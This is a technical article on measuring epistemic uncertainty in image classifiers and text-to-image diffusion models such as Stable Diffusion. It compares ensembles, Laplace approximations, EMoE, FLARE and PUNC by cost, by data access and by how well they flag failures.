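| Detecting similar out-of-distribution inputs | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Detecting very different out-of-distribution inputs | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The numbers are low because the tasks test different abilities, not because of chance variation between training runs. Repeating the regret ranking with different random seeds gave a correlation of more than 0.9 on both datasets. The best possible score for out-of-distribution detection depends only on how common an input is in each of the two sources, not on the model's predictions. On CIFAR-10H, a method's success at recognising unfamiliar inputs is therefore almost no guide to how well it finds avoidable errors.

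Selective prediction agreed so well with regret on CIFAR-10H partly because regret made up about 69 percent of the expected loss. The inputs with the highest loss were therefore mostly those with the highest regret. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of annotators' answers for Treeversity#6, a set of plant photographs, regret made up only 23 percent of the loss, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

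Deep ensembles remain a sensible default for a tester with enough compute to run them, especially for finding unfamiliar inputs. For catching errors on familiar inputs, the baseline is the single network's own confidence, and the 2026 comparisons show that many elaborate methods do no better.

### What the methods cost

Hofman and colleagues trained a single ImageNet model in about 3 hours on one graphics processor and an ensemble-based one in about 25 hours. On CIFAR-10, the times were about 30 minutes and 5 hours. Their deep ensembles had ten members, twice the usual number. Training an ensemble is practical for classifiers of this size, but not for generators with billions of weights.

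An outside tester often has neither the model's weights nor its training data, and this can be a harder limit than computing time. Of these methods, only error prediction needs neither, but it requires newly labelled examples. In the table, $M$ is the number of ensemble members, $n$ is the number of weights, and memory is relative to one ordinary network unless the entry gives a size.

| Method | Training runs | Memory | Forward passes per input | Access to weights | Access to training data |
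|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network | 1, with twice the parameters | 2× | about 20 | yes | yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | none extra if the network has dropout layers | 1× | about 20 | yes, to leave dropout on | no |
| Deep ensemble | $M$, often 5 | $M$× | $M$ | no, only the members' outputs | yes, to train the members |
| Laplace, full | none extra, but a pass over the data for the curvature | $n^2$ further entries | 1, plus the sensitivities | yes | yes |
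| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | none extra, but a pass over the data for the curvature | two further matrices per layer | 1, plus the sensitivities | yes | yes |
| Laplace, last layer | none extra, but a pass over the data for the curvature | 21 MB extra for ResNet-50 with Kronecker factors | 1 | last layer and features | yes |
| Evidential network | 1, with a special loss | about 1× | 1 | yes, to train the new output | yes |
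| Distance-based method | 1, usually with a constraint on the layers | 1×, plus statistics for each class | 1 | yes, for the features | yes |
| Error prediction | 1 for a second, often smaller model | the second model | 1, plus 1 through the second model | no | no, but new labelled examples |

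## Why are these methods impractical for models such as Stable Diffusion?

Sagar and colleagues say that characterising epistemic uncertainty is "not pragmatic" for models such as Stable Diffusion, but they give no measurement, cost estimate or citation to support this. They are mostly right about deep ensembles and the full Laplace approximation. Enough money would remove some of the obstacles, but not all of them. Which ones apply depends on how the model generates images.

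### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion v1 consists of three networks, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that released it. A text encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the prompt into 768 numbers. An autoencoder compresses images. Its encoder turns a 512 by 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) into a latent, a grid of 16,384 numbers, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. The third network, the denoiser, works only on latents, so the model needs much less computation than one that works on pixels.

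To train the denoiser, CompVis took the latent $z_0$ of a captioned image and mixed it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the mixture is 0.5 times the latent plus 0.87 times the noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

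Generation runs the process backwards. The software draws 16,384 random numbers as a starting latent, asks the denoiser for the noise in it, removes a little of that noise and repeats, typically about 50 times. One step is

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t - b_t\, \varepsilon_w(z_t, t, c) + \eta_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_w$ is the prediction of a denoiser with weights $w$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers, and $\eta_t$ is a little fresh noise that some samplers leave out. The decoder then turns the final latent into a picture. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture.

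The denoiser usually runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

Researchers developed the standard methods for models like the ResNet-50 classifiers that Hofman and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which are very different from models such as Stable Diffusion.

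| | ResNet-50 classifier | Stable Diffusion v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 25 million | about 860 million in the denoiser |
| Training time | about 3 GPU-hours | about 150,000 GPU-hours |
| Network passes per output | 1 | about 50, or 100 with guidance |
| Numbers in one output | 1,000 | 786,432 |

The denoiser has only about 34 times as many weights as the classifier, yet its training took about 50,000 times as long. The GPUs may have differed, but not by enough to affect this comparison.

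### Training five denoisers

Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) estimate in *EMoE* that training each member of an ensemble of text-to-image diffusion models would take roughly 150,000 GPU-hours and cost $600,000, or $4 per GPU-hour. CompVis reported a matching number of hours for Stable Diffusion v1. It used 256 GPUs, so one uninterrupted training run would take about 24 days. Training five members on the same machines would take 750,000 GPU-hours and four months, and cost $3 million.

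Most university groups and outside auditors cannot spend that much to test somebody else's model. It is an ordinary expense for a large developer, and many more people can afford to train smaller diffusion models. Training a latent diffusion model on ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes 35 days on one V100, an older type of GPU, according to *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (Berry, Brando and Meger, 2024). Training five such models would take five weeks on five of these GPUs.

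The existing versions of the model would probably make a poor ensemble because they were not trained separately. CompVis released four, v1-1 to v1-4, but v1-3 and v1-4 both continue from v1-2. By the step counts on the model card, v1-4 had completed about four-fifths of its training before it split from v1-3. The versions resemble snapshots from a single run, which tend to stay within one mode.

Separate training might not produce much disagreement either. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Xu and colleagues that diffusion models with different starting weights, or even different architectures, tend to converge to similar functions. Given the same starting noise, they produce similar pictures. This is surprising because the training examples, noise levels and noise are all drawn at random, which one would expect to make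 the networks differ. The proposed explanation is that the loss surface is smooth.

Razafindralambo and colleagues trained ensembles of diffusion models on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on a set of faces. Averaging the members' predictions at each step slightly lowered the denoising loss but did not consistently improve the pictures. Classifier ensembles, by contrast, usually improve noticeably with only two members.

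These experiments did not use text prompts, so ensemble members might still disagree about an unusual prompt. If they agree, they may have learned the subject well, or they may share a mistake, like the classifiers taught that wolves are huskies.

The denoisers in an ensemble would also normally share one text encoder. CompVis used a pretrained encoder and kept it fixed during training. The model card gives "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" as an example of a prompt the model handles badly. If the encoder's output were nearly the same when the colours were swapped, all five denoisers would receive the same ambiguous input, and their agreement would hide the problem. An ensemble that could reveal it would need several text encoders too.

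### A covariance matrix of three exabytes

The Laplace approximation avoids the cost of retraining, but its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet*, a description of a converted copy of the v1.5 denoiser, gives the exact number of trainable parameters as 859,520,964. The size of the full matrix is therefore

$$859{,}520{,}964^2 \approx 7.4 \times 10^{17} \text{ entries}, \quad\text{or about } 2.96 \text{ exabytes at 4 bytes each.}$$

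The matrix would fill the memory of 74 million of the 40-gigabyte GPUs that CompVis used. Because it is symmetric, storing half of it would be enough, but that would still take 37 million GPUs.

Computing the covariance also requires inverting the curvature matrix, or at least factorising it. Factorising a matrix with $n$ rows takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations, which is $2 \times 10^{26}$ here. At $10^{14}$ operations per second each, a generous rate for those GPUs at this precision, all 256 of them together would take about 260 years.

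The number of sensitivities also grows. The denoiser predicts 16,384 numbers, and each has a sensitivity to each of the 860 million weights. Storing these sensitivities at 4 bytes each takes 56 terabytes for a single step of a single picture. Software can multiply by the matrix of sensitivities without storing it, but that takes extra passes through the network.

In practice, researchers would approximate the full covariance matrix of the model's weights. A diagonal approximation takes up only 3.4 gigabytes, and a last-layer approximation is smaller still. According to *v1 inference*, a configuration file for running the model, the denoiser has 320 channels at its base width and four output channels. With the usual three-by-three filters, the last layer has 11,524 weights, and their full covariance matrix takes up 531 megabytes, which would fit on an old laptop.

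So memory is an obstacle only to the faithful version. The last layer contains about 0.0013 percent of the denoiser's weights, and the last-layer approximation treats all other weights as certain. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail in a small example. They trained a diffusion model on points in nine separate clusters. Some generated points fell between the clusters, where there were no training data, and the last-layer method gave them low uncertainty, although a tester would want those points flagged. Gupta and colleagues instead sample weights at random from the whole network, which keeps some sensitivity from every layer.

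### Two thousand passes per prompt

Suppose the tester somehow has five denoisers. For their ImageNet experiments, Berry and colleagues averaged uncertainty over eight samples of starting noise, because a single sample may not be typical. With eight samples, five members and the 50 steps that CompVis used in its own evaluation, scoring one prompt takes

$$50 \times 5 \times 8 = 2{,}000$$

passes through a denoiser, or 4,000 with guidance. That is as much computation as generating 40 pictures.

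Methods that need only one model can be just as demanding. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong et al., 2024) adapts a technique that adds different amounts of noise to a picture and measures how well the model reconstructs it. With its original settings, the technique takes about 50 times as many network passes as generating one picture.

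Scoring prompts with five denoisers costs little compared with training them. Sagar and colleagues put their 27 combinations of attribute, profession and place into 21 templates, which gives 567 possible prompts. Scoring all of them would take as much computation as generating 22,680 pictures. If a picture takes two seconds, that is less than 13 GPU-hours, or about 50 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. The five denoisers would also fit on one 40-gigabyte GPU, since they take up 17 gigabytes at 4 bytes per weight. However, Sagar and colleagues did not have five denoisers, and training them would have cost 60,000 times as much as the scoring.

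The score may not be worth 50 dollars, because the tester could spend the same money on generating 40 pictures for each prompt and checking them for failures. If people have to check the pictures, a score that narrows down the candidates could save labour, since 22,680 pictures is far more than the 1,000 human ratings that Sagar and colleagues collected. But if software can judge the pictures well enough, the tester might as well look for failures directly.

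### Obstacles that money does not remove

Training a new ensemble or fitting a Laplace approximation requires the model's training data, and Berry and colleagues note that developers of text-to-image models often document this data incompletely or not at all. A tester could train an ensemble on other pictures, but the disagreement among its members would then reflect gaps in those pictures, and the model under test may have different gaps.

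The model card for Stable Diffusion v1 names subsets of LAION-2B(en), a collection of images with English captions, as training data and links to a tool for searching the collection. This makes estimating uncertainty less necessary. A tester who suspects that the model was trained on few pictures of Mongolian wrestling can search the collection to check. According to the card, results are also much worse for prompts in languages other than English, a limitation that could be identified without a posterior. Uncertainty estimates would be most useful for models whose training data is secret, but the standard methods are hardest to apply to those models.

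Franchi and colleagues observe that most uncertainty methods either combine several models or need access to a model's internal predictions. Testers cannot buy either one from a company that sells pictures through a website.

Monte Carlo dropout would avoid most of these costs, and Razafindralambo and colleagues recommend it as a light alternative to training separate networks, but it needs a network trained with dropout. *v1 inference* sets the autoencoder's dropout rate to zero and doesn't set one for the denoiser. This file is for running the model, so it doesn't prove how CompVis trained it, but it makes training without dropout likely. The "10 % dropping" on the model card refers to captions, which CompVis left out for a tenth of the examples when training the later versions, to prepare the model for guidance. If a tester added dropout after training, the outputs would vary partly because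 dropout damages a network that wasn't trained with it.

Other diffusion models do have dropout. *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) used a rate of 0.1 in the intermediate layers, and Ho and colleagues had done the same in 2020. According to *Simple diffusion* (2023), a later system by Ho and colleagues generated small pictures with dropout and then enlarged them with networks that had none. *Simple diffusion* itself proposes dropout only in the layers that work at low resolution. A tester of such a model would see disagreement about the overall composition but little about fine detail.

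The pixel distance between two pictures doesn't reliably show whether one of them is wrong. Two correct pictures of a cat can differ in every pixel. Franchi and colleagues give the example of a zebra whose black and white stripes trade places, which makes the distance large although both images show a zebra. The distance can also be small when one picture is wrong, since a sixth finger changes very few pixels.

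Another problem is that the mutual information that works for classifiers easily reaches its maximum in a space of thousands of dimensions. For an ensemble of five, the maximum is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, reached when the members' predictions don't overlap at all. The estimator that Berry and colleagues use includes a term $e^{-d}$ for each pair of members, where $d$ is the squared distance between their predicted latents. If two Stable Diffusion latents differed by only 0.1 in each of their 16,384 numbers, $d$ would be 164 and the term would be practically zero. Once every pair is that far apart, a prompt that all the members handle well gets the same score as one that they all handle badly. In Berry and colleagues' experiments, the estimate climbed to the maximum as the members' denoising paths separated, so the researchers compared the members immediately after the paths split.

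**Sampling noise.** A prompt such as "a car" has many correct pictures, and starting noise determines which one appears. This variation is aleatoric, and a large amount of it can be perfectly healthy. Gupta and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating the variance between generated samples as a measure of the model's uncertainty, because it mixes this variation with epistemic uncertainty. For one number in the latent and one denoising step, the two parts separate neatly:

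$$\mathrm{Var}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t) = \underbrace{\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{b_t^2\, \mathrm{Var}_w\big[\varepsilon_w(z_t, t, c)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the fresh noise $\eta_t$. The sampler fixes this variance in advance, and it is the same for every prompt. But a tester can't subtract a fixed amount from the variation in the final images, because each step feeds into the next and some prompts leave much more room for chance than others. For example, the noise can produce a red car in one picture and a blue one in another.

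Suppose two ensemble members each generate a picture from the same two samples of starting noise. One pixel has brightness 40 and 60 in the first member's pictures, and 42 and 62 in the second's. The variance of the four values is 101. Of this, 100 is the average variance within each member, which comes from the noise, and 1 comes from the difference between the members' means of 50 and 52. A tester who took one picture from each member, with different noise, might get 40 and 62, whose variance of 121 is almost entirely due to the noise.

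The remedy is to give both members the same starting noise, as Berry and colleagues do in *EMoE*. The members then predict 40 and 42, or 60 and 62, and the variance is 1 each time. This requires several members and control over the noise. A single model with no measure of uncertainty about its weights gives only one prediction for each sample of noise, so there is nothing to compare it with.

### Larger and more closed models

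Stable Diffusion v1 is small by current standards and unusually well documented. Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly cost around 10 million dollars to train, so an ensemble of five would cost about 50 million. The full covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so for a denoiser ten times the size of v1's it would take up about 296 exabytes, a hundred times as much. Five copies of that larger denoiser would need 172 gigabytes and would no longer fit on one of the GPUs that CompVis used.

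Sampling has become less of an obstacle because researchers have trained generators that need only a few steps. With four steps, five ensemble members and eight noise samples, the number of passes falls from 2,000 to 160. The time saved is proportionally smaller, because each pass through a larger network takes longer.

Lack of access is the main obstacle for current commercial systems. The developers of frontier language models generally keep the weights and training data secret, and often the number of weights too, so an outsider can't even calculate how large the covariance matrix would be. Language models do have an advantage over image generators: they assign an explicit probability to every possible next word, so entropy is easy to compute where the provider reveals those probabilities. But this entropy also reflects differences in wording that don't affect meaning, since two sentences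 can use entirely different words and mean the same thing.

For a closed image generator, the tester can still request two pictures for the same prompt and measure how similar they are. Franchi and colleagues included this test among their baselines because it works with any text-to-image model. It needs only two pictures, but it has the same problems with sampling noise and measuring distance. The prompt "a car" may well get a higher uncertainty score than a prompt for an obscure object that the model draws wrongly in the same way every time.

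## Which substitutes have been built for image and video generators, and do they work?

A tester who cannot train five denoisers can instead retrain a small part of one model several times, combine models that other people have published, approximate the posterior around existing weights, or ignore the weights and examine only the pictures. Researchers have tried all four. Some of the resulting scores respond to unfamiliar subjects, but there is much weaker evidence that a high score means a bad picture.

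### Retraining only the class labels

In 2024 Berry and colleagues introduced DECU (Diffusion Ensembles for Capturing Uncertainty), which works with a diffusion model that generates images from ImageNet class labels instead of text prompts. A small embedding layer in the model turns a label such as "moving van" into a list of numbers for the denoiser. They froze the denoiser and autoencoder of a trained model, then trained five new embedding layers from random starting values, each on a different selection of images. Each layer had 512,000 weights to train instead of 456 million. Training one still took seven days on an A100 GPU, but that was 87 percent less training than the full model needs.

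To test whether the members' disagreement reflected a lack of data, the researchers varied the number of training images per class. They used one image for each of 100 classes, 10 for each of another 100, 100 for each of a further 100, and all 1,300 for each of the remaining 700. Uncertainty was lower on average for classes with more images, as the theory predicts.

Berry and colleagues show the uncertainty scores only as a graph, but they give numbers for a related quantity, the similarity (SSIM) between pictures from different members. Identical pictures have an SSIM of 1. When the members worked separately from the first denoising step, the average was 0.36 for classes with one image, 0.37 with 10, 0.41 with 100 and 0.51 with 1,300, with standard deviations from 0.09 to 0.13. If the values are roughly normally distributed, similarity would separate one-image classes from 1,300-image classes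 with an AUROC of about 0.83, but from ten-image classes with an AUROC of about 0.53, which is close to guessing.

The trend may also reflect too little training on the small classes, rather than too little data. Each member went through the training set of 921,100 images about 31 times, seeing about 28 million images, counting repeats. It therefore saw the picture for a one-image class about 31 times, and pictures from a full class about 40,000 times. Each class has its own entry in the embedding layer, so the entry for a one-image class may have stayed close to its random starting value. The members would then disagree because they started from different values. Showing the single picture 40,000 times could separate the two explanations.

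The frozen denoiser is a bigger limitation for a tester. All five members share it, so they probably share its mistakes. If the denoiser draws hands with six fingers, five different versions of the label "violinist" won't make the members disagree about the hands. Berry and colleagues also measured uncertainty at the last of 200 denoising steps, after one randomly chosen member had done all the earlier ones. By then the composition is settled, so the members can disagree only about fine details.

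DECU's experiment therefore supports the claim that computed uncertainty is high where a model lacks data, at least for large differences in data. Berry and colleagues show only through examples that classes with one image came out worse. They didn't identify which individual pictures were failures and check whether those had the highest uncertainty.

### Borrowing finished models

Hobbyists and companies have trained Stable Diffusion further for their own purposes, and thousands of the resulting versions are free to download. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) built an ensemble from four of them without any additional training. They call the method EMoE (Epistemic Mixture of Experts).

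A mixture of experts is a network in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts, while the experts share all the other layers. Normally a gate picks the experts that suit the prompt and blends their outputs. EMoE keeps the outputs of the four experts separate at the first layer that uses the prompt, and carries each one through the denoiser on its own path. In later layers, every path blends the experts as usual. In the middle of the denoiser, each path $i$ has produced a list of 81,920 numbers $m_{i,k}$, and the uncertainty of the prompt $c$ is the average variance between the paths:

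$$U(c) = \frac{1}{81{,}920}\sum_{k} \mathrm{Var}_i\big[m_{i,k}(c)\big] .$$

The score is available after the first denoising step, so the user can stop before generating the picture. Generating a picture with its score takes 5.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.58 seconds without it. Because of the shared layers, the combined network has only about 1.5 times as many weights as a single model.

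The four experts are an unusual ensemble, however, because one was tuned for realistic photographs, one for anime, and two for fantasy and "dreamlike" art. Members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same task, so when they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. A photographic model and an anime model can disagree about "a woman in the rain" even though both can draw her well. The experts also share a text encoder, so they would share any error it makes in interpreting the prompt.

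Berry and colleagues partly answer the first objection with a second ensemble, made of Stable Diffusion v1-2, v1-3, v1-4 and v1-5, which have no separate styles. They report that disagreement among these versions was still related to picture quality, even though the versions share much of their training.

### A gap of 0.36 points

The main test used 40,000 English captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Berry and colleagues computed the uncertainty of each caption and used it to sort the captions into four equal groups. They measured how well the generated pictures fitted the captions using the CLIP score, which comes from a separate network trained to match pictures with text. They also used two other automatic scores. One estimated how attractive people would find a picture, and the other, Image Reward, estimated how much people would prefer it given the prompt.

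| Quarter of prompts | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | Image Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain | 31.58 | 5.76 | 0.292 |
| Second | 31.55 | 5.74 | 0.290 |
| Third | 31.41 | 5.73 | 0.273 |
| Most uncertain | 31.22 | 5.68 | 0.266 |

All three scores fall steadily as uncertainty rises. A test for a downward trend in the CLIP score gave a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-19}$, so the trend is almost certainly real. But with 40,000 prompts, even a tiny effect can produce a p-value this small.

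The effect is tiny. The p-value implies that the CLIP scores of individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 3 points, more than eight times the gap between the average scores of the most and least uncertain quarters. (Berry and colleagues label the "± 0.15" or "± 0.16" beside each average a standard deviation, but it cannot be the spread of individual prompts.) A prompt picked at random from the most uncertain quarter will have a lower CLIP score than one from the least uncertain quarter about 53 percent of the time.

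Suppose the tester counts the worst-scoring tenth of all pictures as failures. A random sample of 1,000 pictures then contains about 100 failures. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 1,000 pictures from the most uncertain quarter contain about 113. Those 13 extra failures may not justify computing the uncertainty score, which requires the model's weights and about 2 extra seconds per picture, more than half the time needed to generate another picture.

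Berry and colleagues point out that the COCO prompts are all familiar, so we should expect only small differences. That is a fair defence of EMoE as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it also means that most failures on familiar prompts have causes the score does not capture.

The trend held on 10,000 captions from another collection, CC3M, where the CLIP score fell from 30.07 to 29.57. This second test matters because Berry and colleagues used the 40,000 COCO prompts both to compare versions of their method and to test it. Those comparisons also show that the effect is fragile. With two or three experts instead of four, the least uncertain group no longer had the highest CLIP score. DECU's measure of disagreement didn't produce the downward trend on either collection.

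### Finnish teddy bears

Unfamiliar prompts should be an easier test for EMoE, so Berry and colleagues translated 10,000 of the English captions into Finnish. The pictures were much worse. Average Image Reward fell from 0.27 to −2.14, about 90 times the difference between the top and bottom quarters of the English prompts. Average uncertainty rose from 0.37 to 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.14 for English and 0.19 for Finnish.

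If both sets of uncertainty scores were normally distributed, these numbers would give an AUROC of about 0.68 for distinguishing Finnish prompts from English ones. That is better than guessing, but language-detection software would distinguish them almost perfectly. Many Finnish prompts have lower uncertainty than a typical English prompt, even though the model handles hardly any of them correctly.

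The word "pizza" is the same in Finnish and English, and Finnish prompts that contained it gave pictures that fitted the text better. About 47 percent of these prompts fell into the least uncertain quarter of the Finnish set, which suggests that the score tracks something real. For English prompts about pizza, the figure was 22 percent, about what chance would give.

Berry and colleagues then translated 1,000 captions into 23 more languages and compared each language's average uncertainty with its average CLIP score. The correlation was −0.79 with CLIP score and −0.73 with Image Reward. Languages with more native speakers tended to have lower uncertainty and better pictures, and European languages did better than others.

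The correlation of −0.79 looks far more useful than the gap of 0.36 points partly because it describes 25 averages rather than individual prompts. Averaging over 1,000 prompts shrinks random variation by a factor of about 32, so even a weak signal can be detected. The differences between languages are also much larger than those between English captions.

This makes EMoE more promising to a tester for comparing groups of prompts than for judging single pictures. A language the model handles badly, for example, is a failure region. But the tester has to think of the groups first, and with a list of 25 languages, they could instead generate some pictures for each and look at them.

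### Estimating uncertainty from the existing weights

An ensemble of borrowed models measures disagreement between those models, while a tester usually cares about one particular model. The Laplace approximation starts from that model's own weights. BayesDiff, which Kou and colleagues published in 2024, applies it to the last layer of the denoiser to get a variance for each noise prediction, then carries this variance through the remaining denoising steps. For one number in the latent, taking the variance of both sides of the update rule gives

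$$\mathrm{Var}(z_{t-1}) = a_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_t) + b_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_t) - 2a_tb_t\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_t, \varepsilon_t) + \sigma_t^2 ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the predicted noise and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the fresh noise that the sampler adds.

Gupta and colleagues object that this total mixes doubt about the weights with the randomness of sampling. Their own method, FLARE (Fisher–Laplace Randomized Estimator), treats the random noise as fixed and keeps only the part that comes from the weights. If $v_t$ is this epistemic variance, $g_t$ the sensitivity of the noise prediction to each weight, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the weights from the Laplace approximation, then

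$$v_{t-1} = a_t^2\, v_t + b_t^2\; g_t^\top \Sigma\, g_t .$$

For example, let $a_t = 1$, $b_t = 0.5$ and $v_t = 0.04$, and suppose uncertainty about the weights gives the noise prediction a variance of 0.16. FLARE's new variance is $0.04 + 0.25 \times 0.16 = 0.08$. If the fresh sampling noise has a variance of 0.09, including it raises the total to 0.17, more than half of which comes from that noise.

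But including the noise matters less than this example suggests. $\sigma_t^2$ is the same for every picture, so it cannot by itself change which picture ranks as the most uncertain. Sampling noise can affect the ranking only through the covariance term, which depends on how the denoiser's output changes with the latent.

The choice of weights seems to matter more. In the example with nine clusters, BayesDiff and the last-layer method both gave low uncertainty to the implausible points between clusters. FLARE gave them high uncertainty, and discarding every point above an uncertainty threshold left nine clean clusters. The last-layer method was FLARE with a different choice of weights, so sampling noise cannot explain its failure, and FLARE evidently did better because it sampled weights from the whole network.

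Gupta and colleagues then trained diffusion models to generate three kinds of artificial curves: sine waves, chirps (waves whose frequency changes over time) and sine waves that die away. They used each method to discard the more uncertain curves, keeping a quarter of the chirps and half of the others. A second network, the discriminator, then tried to tell the remaining curves from the training data. If filtering lowers the discriminator's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.56, its lead over guessing (0.50) shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, a reduction of 80 percent.

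| Share of the discriminator's lead removed | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped sine waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

The negative number means filtering made the curves easier to recognise as fake. The text of the paper gives FLARE's result on the damped waves as 76 percent instead of 85, but FLARE comes out ahead with either figure.

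This experiment is closer to what a tester needs than the DECU and EMoE experiments, because it checks whether outputs with high uncertainty are implausible. However, Gupta and colleagues used small artificial problems and ran the rival methods themselves. They leave images to future work and acknowledge that measuring the curvature of very large diffusion models remains demanding.

FLARE would be hard to apply to Stable Diffusion because of the computation required. To score one picture, the method solves a system of equations for every output of the denoiser at every step, which makes 819,200 systems for 16,384 outputs and 50 steps. Using a random sample of the outputs would reduce this number, but each system would still have as many unknowns as FLARE has sampled weights.

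FLARE's guarantee doesn't cover Stable Diffusion either. Gupta and colleagues prove that the error from sampling $m$ weights shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, so sampling four times as many weights halves the error. The proof holds only if $m$ is at least the number of training images used to measure the curvature, multiplied by the number of outputs per image. Even sampling all 860 million of Stable Diffusion's weights would allow only about 52,000 images, a tiny fraction of the number CompVis trained it on.

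The proof also sets the damping to zero in a way that assigns no variance to combinations of weights that the training data leave undetermined. The actual algorithm uses a small positive damping, which gives those combinations the most variance. The model's lack of knowledge should show in those same combinations, so the proof does not cover the part that matters most to a tester.

FLARE's recursion multiplies the variance from earlier steps by the fixed number $a_t^2$ and ignores how the denoiser's output changes when the latent shifts. This change could be large near the midpoint between two clusters, where a small shift can decide which cluster a point ends up in. FLARE still worked between the clusters, but its variance can't be relied on as an accurate error bar.

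Two other methods also vary the weights. One is generative uncertainty (Jazbec and colleagues, 2025). According to Gupta and colleagues, it also uses a last-layer Laplace approximation and needs several passes through the model for each sample. If its posterior covers only the last layer, it could have the same blind spot between clusters.

HyperDM, by Chan and colleagues (2024), uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Different random inputs produce different denoisers, so a single training run can supply as many ensemble members as the user wants. Chan and colleagues applied it to weather prediction. The drawback for a tester is that the hypernetwork has to be trained, so it can produce an ensemble for a new model but cannot measure the uncertainty of an existing Stable Diffusion checkpoint.

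### Asking another model to describe the picture

Franchi and colleagues' method, PUNC (Prompt-based UNCertainty Estimation), does not use the weights. It generates one picture from the prompt, has a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) caption it, and compares the caption with the prompt. If the two differ a lot, PUNC assigns high uncertainty.

ROUGE-L, one of the comparison measures, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the caption. Dividing its length by the length of the prompt gives recall, and dividing by the length of the caption gives precision. Suppose the prompt is "a red panda on a bicycle" and the caption is "a bear on a bicycle in a park". The common sequence is "a on a bicycle", so recall is 4/6, or 0.67, and precision is 4/8, or 0.5.

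Franchi and colleagues use low recall as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, because a model that hasn't learned what a red panda is will leave it out. They use low precision as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, because a vague prompt lets the model add things, such as the park. A second measure, BERTScore, compares the meanings of words, so "bike" can match "bicycle".

Franchi and colleagues tested PUNC on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three other text-to-image models. The ordinary prompts were detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs, written by the language model GPT-4. The prompts on unfamiliar subjects were descriptions of microscope images, remote-sensing images and textures, written by the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT. AUROC here measures how well the score separates these prompts from the ordinary ones, not how well it separates bad pictures from good ones. With Molmo as the captioning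 model, ROUGE-L recall had an average AUROC of 0.91 for microscope prompts and 0.89 for remote sensing, but only 0.57 for textures. They suspect that the text-to-image models had seen textures in training.

Even a score of 0.91 would leave a tester with many false alarms, because PUNC has to flag 41 percent of the ordinary prompts to catch 95 percent of the microscope prompts.

The rival methods, which compared generated pictures with each other, did badly. One measures the difference between two pictures from the same prompt using LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. Its AUROC on the microscope prompts was 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because two pictures for a microscope prompt were usually more alike than two pictures for an ordinary prompt. A model can therefore be very consistent about something it doesn't know, which is a danger for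 anyone testing a closed generator this way. The comparison is not entirely fair, since microscope images also tend to have less varied content than photographs.

With the same distance, adding noise to a picture and reconstructing it gave an AUROC of 0.83 on remote sensing but 0.22 on microscopy. A similar method that masks parts of the picture gave 0.85 and 0.23. A tester who doesn't know the subject in advance wouldn't know which way to read such a score. On textures, though, the noise method gave 0.73 when measured by the squared difference between pixels, clearly better than PUNC.

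### Does PUNC measure uncertainty?

PUNC is a form of failure detection, though it is presented as uncertainty estimation. Another model judges whether a single picture matches the prompt. PUNC uses only one set of weights and doesn't compare plausible networks, so it has no second-order distribution, even implicitly.

A good caption can reveal even a mistake that every member of an ensemble would make. But the tester must generate the picture first, so they cannot use the score to choose which prompts to run.

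It also depends heavily on the captioning model. Franchi and colleagues repeated the test with two other captioning models, and the average AUROC of ROUGE-L recall changed dramatically:

| Captioning model | Microscope prompts | Remote-sensing prompts | Texture prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

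The generators and prompts were the same each time, so the generators' lack of knowledge was too. Much of the score must therefore come from how the captioning model writes and what it recognises. A perfect picture of cell nuclei gets low recall if the captioning model describes them as purple dots. One could check for this by captioning the real microscope images and seeing whether they score better than the generated ones.

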